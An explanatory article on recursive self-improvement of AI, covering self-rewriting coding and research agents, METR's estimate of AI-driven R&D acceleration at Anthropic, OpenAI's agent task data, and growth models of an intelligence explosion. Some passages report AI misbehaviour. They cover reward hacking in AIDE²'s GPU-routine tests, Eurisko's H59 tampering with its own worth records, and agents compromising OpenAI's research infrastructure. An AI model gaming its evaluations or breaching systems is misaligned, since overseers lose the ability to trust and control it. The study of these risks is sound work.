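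The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. They transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 percent.

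### Which parts of the method mattered

In one of two comparisons, Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so each round built on the latest working agent. A single bad change then made all later rounds harder, and the system did worse.

In the other comparison, the first agent wrote every change, however good the later agents became. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, while the full system kept improving. The only difference was which agent did the rewriting, so this is evidence that the evolved agents were better at making further improvements.

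The comparison is also with an agent that had a very weak editor. The researchers had deliberately made this first agent simple, and it had to replace an entire file to change one line, which is a serious handicap for an agent whose job is to rewrite code. Fixing this would help with both the benchmark and self-improvement. Once an agent has good editing tools, a higher programming score may not make it much better at deciding what to change next.

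The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that the two abilities go together. Its rules for keeping agents and choosing parents also stay fixed, so the system rewrites the editor but not the rest of the search. It is also slow, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and incurring substantial language model fees.

Several successors change these parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as using the performance of an agent's whole family of descendants to guide the search. This suggests that an agent's own score doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be. Another system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications, which is closer to what Lenat wanted when he let Eurisko edit its own control loop. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its tools while working on a task.

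### How AIDE² rewrites a research agent

Programming is only part of AI research, so an agent can become a better programmer without becoming a better researcher. AIDE², which the company Weco AI published in September 2026, is designed to improve research ability directly. It has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to improve. The task might be to train a more accurate model or find a better algorithm for a programming contest. The agent proposes changes, runs them and sees a public score, then repeats this until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. It then submits one solution.

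The outer loop tries to improve the research agent's own code. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The system tests the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks and keeps the rewrite only if the average grade rises.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes three precautions. One is that the grade comes from hidden data the research agent never sees, so the agent can't directly tune its solutions to that data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public scores, so without the hidden data the loop would have accepted many changes that did not really help.

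As a second precaution, every version gets the same budget for each task, covering both the language model and running the code. An agent can't win by spending more in total, but it can win by spending less on each step and taking more steps. Finally, the language models stay fixed, so better models cannot account for the gains. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, ran every version of the research agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop.

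### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Of two repeat runs, one accepted only two rewrites and the other four.

Eight days can't be compared directly with two years, because the outer loop depended on those two years of work. Weco's human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite in the main run. None of the agents it improved took over that job, so the main run was not yet recursive in the strict sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer because its agents rewrite themselves.

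The final agent differed from the first mainly in how it searched and how much history it put in each prompt. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into each prompt. The final agent switched among five general strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. Every fifth step, it tried to improve the best solution so far with a different strategy. Its prompts contained a short summary instead of the full history, which made them up to 50 times shorter by the end of a run.

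The loop also tried several standard ideas from evolutionary search. One rewrite divided the solutions into separate populations that occasionally exchanged members, as Koza's processors did, and scored 0.021 below the best version at the time. Other rewrites combined the answers of several model calls by majority vote. The loop kept none of these, because the extra calls used money the agent could have spent on more attempts.

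Some of the new code does nothing useful. One accepted rule adjusts scores to avoid choosing a solution that scored well only by luck, but when the researchers checked the agent's later runs, the rule had never changed its choice. Programs evolved through genetic programming also accumulate useless code. In this case, the useless code makes the agent harder for Weco's engineers to understand and maintain.

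The final agent also included a small patch for a flaw in one task's scoring script that made every test fail if any single test failed. The patch was legitimate and useful, but it may have raised the agent's score without making it a better researcher.

### Results outside the training tasks

A grade is likely to be somewhat inflated if the loop has used it to choose among dozens of rewrites, so results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of AI research problems. In the fourth, the agents had to improve a weather-forecasting program.

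| Benchmark | First agent | Version accepted at step 47 | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (average percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill score) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-engineered one on the programming contests and matched it on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because the training tasks included nothing like it, but it comes from one problem with three runs per agent.

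Most of the improvement came in the first half of the search. Between step 47 and the final agent, performance rose on the programming contests but hardly changed elsewhere. This looks more like diminishing returns than acceleration, although two versions are too few to establish a trend.

FML-Bench limited agents by the number of steps, whereas the other three benchmarks limited them mainly by cost. Short prompts let an agent take more steps under a cost limit, but not under a step limit. That may be why the final agent's advantage over the human-engineered one disappeared on FML-Bench. If so, part of what AIDE² discovered is how to avoid waste, and there is only so much waste to cut.

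### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects agents by their scores might produce agents that cheat. To check, the researchers had the agents speed up small routines for graphics processors, a type of task the search had not used. The agents could see how fast a routine ran by itself. The researchers then put each routine into a program that trains a neural network, where it had to work under realistic conditions.

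A routine counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2 percent faster by itself but either kept less than half of that speedup in the training program or crashed there. The first agent did this in 55 percent of 38 cases. The rate was 39 percent for the version from step 47, 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the human-engineered agent.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The drop from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only three cases, which could easily be chance. The test also doesn't distinguish a deliberate trick from a routine that the agent fitted too closely to the test it could see.

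The hidden grading may explain the improvement. Agents whose solutions did well only on the public score tended to get low grades, so the search favored versions that produced more robust solutions. The final agent includes a standing reminder to the language model that hidden data will determine the score. However, the researchers did not test which rewrites caused the improvement.

This is a better outcome than Eurisko's, probably because Eurisko's H59 could write directly to the records that determined its worth, while AIDE²'s research agents had no access to the hidden data and the rule for accepting a rewrite stayed fixed. The result is encouraging for loops with a well-protected evaluator, but it does not show that self-rewriting reduces cheating in general.

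### The ignition test

None of these gains shows that AIDE² was getting better at improving itself, because a fixed search procedure can also raise a score several times in a row. Weco's researchers therefore ran an ignition test on one of the improved agents.

The researchers put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and had it rewrite a copy of itself. For comparison, they had the human-engineered agent rewrite the same starting version. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 version and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent.

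The gap of 0.002 is well within noise, since the researchers dismiss even differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between versions. But the improved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-engineered agent took about 40. Doubling the speed would be an important result, but three runs per agent, with large differences between runs, are not enough to establish it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* calls the test inconclusive.

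The final grades may also be a poor way to compare the two. The main run, which also continued from the version at step 47, ended at 0.778. If these tasks leave little room for improvement above about 0.78, a good improver and an excellent one would finish at nearly the same grade. Speed would then be the more useful measure, and harder tasks would make a better test.

The ignition test matters more to the case for a sudden takeoff than the gains do, because an agent that is much better at research but no better at rewriting agents would not make the next round faster or more productive. The loop can accelerate only if each new version improves at rewriting agents by enough to make up for the easier changes running out.

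The version from step 47 had beaten the human-engineered agent on three of the four outside benchmarks and matched it on the fourth, but it had no clear advantage in the outer loop. Skill at research tasks may not carry over fully to redesigning a research agent, or the benefit may be too small for six runs to detect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's more positive comparison used a deliberately weak first agent, while Weco's used a strong one. The two results would be consistent if self-rewriting helps a great deal at first, when the tools are crude, and much less later.

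Weco sells research agents, so its commercial interest in showing that they can improve themselves is a reason to want independent replication. The company did, however, report a test that failed to support its most ambitious hope.

Both systems also changed only the harness, which can matter a great deal. On the programming contests, with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the first harness. This comparison somewhat overstates the final harness's advantage, because 48 of the runs with the first harness at that budget ended early when the prompts became too long for the model. On the machine-learning competitions, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

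Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their agents can do. They suggest future agents could rewrite the model's training code, but did not try this because of the cost and complexity.

Getting better evidence about ignition will take a lot of time or money, even if no model is retrained. The six runs in Weco's test involved up to 300 rewrites, about three times as many as the main run. At the main run's pace, they would take about 24 days. Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many runs. A company could save time by spending money to do them all at once. But if it wanted reliable evidence before putting each new agent in charge, it would spend far more on testing these agents than on using them.

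## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: how much still runs through people

Anthropic and OpenAI have the resources to change the model as well as the harness, and both now use their models to help build the next ones. This is the largest design loop now running, and each full turn produces a new model. It differs from genetic programming in that gradient descent adjusts the models' weights, AI agents propose informed changes to code, data and experiments, and people set the direction.

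### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, studied this loop unusually closely. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing, hiring and AI use. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

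METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so unreleased and public models are on the same timeline. The trend became steeper after October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025.

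METR produced several estimates of the speedup, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

| Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9× | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models |
| 1.5× to 2.8× | The 95 percent confidence interval around that figure |
| 1.1× to 2.9× | Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks |
| 1.4× | An analysis that includes models from all developers |
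| About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising | METR's overall judgment |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and treats the choice of models as fixed.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from the fact that nobody can observe the difficulty of benchmark problems directly, so anyone building an index of this kind has to assume how it is distributed. Going from 60 to 80 percent on a benchmark is a bigger step if the newly solved problems are much harder than the old ones than if they are only slightly harder. METR tried several assumptions, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The low end of the range would mean there is hardly any acceleration.

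METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public data are not enough to tell which is right.

Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgment of about 2, which also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can grade the result. The best models now get close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

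Even a true doubling of the pace would be far from a sudden takeoff, which would require the pace to keep rising, and one acceleration is little evidence that there will be another.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have sped up by about 20 percent without it. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

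The evidence that AI contributed to the speedup comes partly from ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the speedup began.

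A bigger model could be one of those causes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than its predecessors, and a one-time jump in size would make the whole trend look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this was a reasonable reading of the public models but doesn't fit the newer unreleased ones, which continue the steep climb. dprkay accepts that a jump alone cannot explain the data. But a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well, and it leaves a smaller acceleration to attribute to AI.

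A harder objection is that Anthropic's recent speedup may simply come from a change in training that OpenAI made earlier. In 2024 OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising 90 percent faster in April of that year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly because OpenAI's models were improving faster. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

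The objection stands despite the unreleased models, because a better training method could change the trend permanently, just as AI assistance could. METR's account is compatible with the objection for late 2025. For October 2026, METR must assume that AI's help grew as the earlier causes faded, keeping the trend about as steep. That could have happened, since new training methods usually bring their easiest gains first, but the published scores would look the same if AI had contributed much less.

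Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI sped up the researchers and argues that METR gives it too much of the credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

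In this formula, labor includes work by AI, and doubling the rate of progress with labor alone takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If research computing grows at the same rate as labor, doubling both is enough, and labor contributes 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the 80 percent that METR assigns to AI were a mixture of labor and computing in these proportions, AI labor would account for about 44 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that the share is below half.

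Separating AI's contribution from that of extra computing power matters for estimating how fast the loop could run. A company can start another thousand copies of an agent in minutes, but more computing power has to come from new chips and data centers, or from some other use. This difference remains even if one credits AI with the whole gain, on the grounds that Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful.

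### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

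The redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide between METR and its critics. For example, figures on how much each training method contributed might show whether nostalgebraist is right. But METR cautions that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the disagreement.

METR also had limited access, working from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

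Anthropic's public summary of how much AI was speeding up its research differed from the private version. In August the public summary said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

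### Code and the feeling of speed

The companies' own measures are much higher, especially for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". By the third quarter, code per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

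If METR is right, code output rose 45-fold while the pace of progress roughly doubled. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern on GitHub, where most of the extra code never turned into releases.

Code output still provides some evidence about research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from the earlier 8-fold increase that coding agents more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. This assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as one written before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

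Researchers' own estimates are larger. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If labor had risen twelvefold, progress would be almost four times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, even with no extra computing. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a claimed fourfold speedup. Taken literally, that claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers that very unlikely.

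People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, participants typically said that AI tools made them 3 times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because some of the work done faster matters little. METR suspected that even these answers were too high.

A randomized experiment would be more reliable but has become hard to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20 percent slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the follow-up gave unreliable results because many developers would not take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most.

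### Research tasks that agents complete

Both companies also measure how much research their agents can do. The figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
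| Anthropic: share of research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

In Anthropic's measure, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The company weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the 26 percent of work that Claude leads had taken no human time, Amdahl's law implies that the whole process would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. The calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have run without AI.

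OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. Researchers may have learned what to delegate as well as getting better agents. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

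A research project is a chain of such tasks. If each had a 46 percent chance of success and the results were independent, an agent would get through four in a row without help less than 5 percent of the time. Agents can retry a failed task, but someone or something has to notice the failure. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

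Researchers find the agents worth paying for. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from about $600 in mid-August. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that implies agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive, which is closer to METR's estimate than to the results of the emoji polls.

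### What people still do

People at OpenAI still choose the research questions, and the September report states explicitly that they set the priorities. The report divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, but length is a poor measure of who does the planning, since a decision that sets a team's work for six months might take one sentence.

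There are signs that agents are starting to contribute here. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025. With Mythos Preview, the figure was 64 percent, a result that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates to April 2026. The test used moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, so the human choice was unusually easy to beat. Anthropic says Claude has not yet shown the judgment to choose which problems matter most. Researchers at OpenAI credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they examined, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

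People also judge the results. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", output that looks finished but is poor. In genetic programming, the evaluator rejects bad candidates with almost no effort. But when an agent writes a plausible but mistaken analysis of an experiment, a researcher may need hours to find the mistake. Faster agents also produce more analyses to check.

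Allocating computing power is a third job that people still do. OpenAI's staff decide which systems to scale up, pause or release. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

The same staff can stop the loop. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on Astra again for security reasons, and computing for models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers shifted computing to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so restricting one project barely changed the total computing in use.

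Finally, people approve changes. Anthropic describes a case where Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have taken a minute or a day to answer, depending on how carefully they checked and whether they were awake when Claude asked. As with code review, a company can shorten this step by checking less or by having another AI system do the checking.

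The more of each cycle these four jobs take up, the more they limit the loop, but neither company has published their share. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

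### Which "self" is improving

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio has asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Claude helps people write code and run experiments that produce a different model, on chips that other companies designed and manufactured. It does not rewrite its own weights, so if Claude is the self, it is doing only part of the improving. The self could instead be Anthropic, including its staff and data centers, but that kind of self-improvement is much more familiar. Chip companies have used computers to design better computers for decades without a sudden takeoff.

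The question of what to call the loop helps identify what would count as evidence for a takeoff, but it does not refute the argument, because a loop can speed up under any name. A company that improves its products by hiring people and buying chips can grow only as fast as it finds them. The case for a takeoff depends on each model doing more of the next round's work, and doing it better than the last model did.

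Anthropic has one result that resembles an ignition test. It asks each new model to speed up the same piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the task has a clear score and a fixed starting point that leaves a lot of room for improvement. The code behind a leading company's real training runs probably has much less room for improvement, as AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving on Gemini suggests.

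## When an automated loop would accelerate

Taking people out of a design loop speeds it up, but only once. The ten-day cycle described earlier lasts 1.9 days once machines do their part ten times faster, and one of those days goes to human decisions. Without that day, every cycle takes 0.9 days, so the loop runs about twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating. Removing people also removes the limit set by Amdahl's law, so the loop benefits in full from any later gain in machine speed, but something still has to produce that gain.

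A sudden takeoff requires gains that compound, with each round making the next one faster or more productive. But progress gets harder as the easier improvements run out. Economists have a simple model for weighing these two effects.

### The growth model

Charles Jones, an economist who also worked on the study of Moore's law, proposed the model in 1995 for economic growth. AI researchers have adapted it by letting *S* stand for software quality, measured by how much research an AI system can do on a fixed set of computers. Doubling *S* is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the system. The model is:

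growth rate of *S* ∝ (research effort)^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort raises the growth rate. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. A lower value means researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With λ and β both equal to 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as much effort to improve at the same rate.

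While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, effort rises in proportion to *S*, because better software does more research on the same computers. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β), so it rises as *S* grows if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

Suppose λ is 1. With β = 0.8, *r* is 1.25 and each doubling of *S* takes 13 percent less time than the last. With β = 1.25, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. The table shows the total time, counting the time for the first doubling as 1.

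| Doublings | Total improvement | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32× | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | About 1,000× | 5.8 | 10 | 24.6 |
| 20 | About 1,000,000× | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |

For the first thousandfold improvement, the length of the first doubling can matter more than whether the loop accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and suppose that full automation might cut the doubling time to one month. If the first doubling took one month, the accelerating loop would make software 1,000 times better in about six months, and the slowing loop would take about two years. If the first doubling took six months, even the accelerating loop would need almost three years.

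With β = 0.8, an infinite series of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. Taken literally, the formula makes software infinitely good in 7.7 months. This is impossible because a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Each round must also last at least as long as the experiments it needs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that with infinitely many researchers, the formula would allow infinite progress in five minutes.

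How far a loop could go before *r* dropped below 1 is very uncertain. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs at the time of their writing used close to 10²⁶. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore take a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. The brain is probably not the most efficient learner possible, so many more doublings may be possible. But room for improvement is not evidence that the improvements are easy to find, which is what β measures.

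### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from the years when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubled every 12 months and software quality doubled every 8 months, *r* would be 1.5.

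Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, many of them by Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill later added one for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a typical annual efficiency gain of 28 percent by the growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The image-recognition estimate was made more carefully, but its 90 percent range still runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

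Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4. They raise the historical estimates once to include omitted kinds of progress, such as better prompting and tools, and again to include new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Each adjustment might double *r*, but both are guesses. Without them, most of the estimates closest to modern AI lie between 1 and 2, and their ranges often extend below 1.

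Most of the AI estimates also measure how much computing it takes to train a system to a given level, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run a trained system. The measures of research effort are flawed too. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in transformers, which owe a lot to work on image recognition. If research outside the counted group grew more slowly, the true *r* would be higher.

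The simple model also assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers what happens while people still do part of it. In this version, both efficiency and capability have to improve fast enough. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a unit of computing on the tasks it can handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do end up limiting the loop's speed. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, with less computing for each.

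Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks AI can complete. Since 2023, the length at which the best models succeed half the time has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. A sample of 96 tasks suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency grew barely faster than the number of researchers.

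In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion because the inputs are weak. Estimates of annual efficiency gains alone range from about 9 percent to more than threefold. Better measurements of efficiency would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

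With a return of 1.07 and λ = 1, ten doublings would take 8.2 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times if the growth rate stayed constant. On this estimate, a loop could pass the mathematical threshold for an explosion and still look like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

### Fifteen percent per point

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold in terms a company could check. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates that progress accelerates without extra people or computing if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

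They then estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave programmers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speedup, which is probably too high. Even that figure works out to 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

The gain per point may have risen since then, as Cunningham and colleagues expected. The multiple that staff reported rose from about 4 in April 2026 to about 12 in October. If Anthropic's models improved by 29 points a year, they gained roughly 14 or 15 points in those six months, so the tripling is equivalent to a gain of about 8 percent per point. The two surveys asked different questions, and neither measured research productivity directly, but they don't suggest that the loop had crossed the threshold.

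Even if an automated loop did accelerate, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI quickly improves some parts of the training process, and then the other parts limit further progress. A routine that already runs at half its maximum speed can only double in speed once, however good the agents become. Such spurts are most likely where checking results takes few resources, which is also where AlphaEvolve found its efficiency gains.

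### Can thinking replace experiments?

All the historical estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and that growth may have caused much of the improvement in software. A software-only loop would add enormous numbers of AI researchers but no extra computers for their experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending at AI companies that computing makes up about two-thirds of the research input. If so, holding computing fixed would cut *r* to a third of its estimated value. The figure for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates would also be below 1. Greenblatt's formula gives labor a weight of 0.55 instead of a third, which would leave the language model figure just above 1. A modest disagreement about the importance of computing can therefore determine whether that figure is above or below 1.

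Both calculations assume that extra thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, though each further experiment takes more thinking to replace. There may instead be a fixed limit on how much extra thinking can speed up progress. Whether there is depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, as it did with writing and reviewing code. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much unlimited thinking could speed up software progress if the two inputs had equal weight.

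| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and machinery in American manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If AI research is similar, even an infinite supply of brilliant researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

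Forethought thinks the elasticity is higher in AI research, probably between 0.83 and 1. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model, whereas a factory cannot run a miniature version of its whole business. Researchers can also design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But small tests can mislead, as they did in the search for the Lion optimizer.

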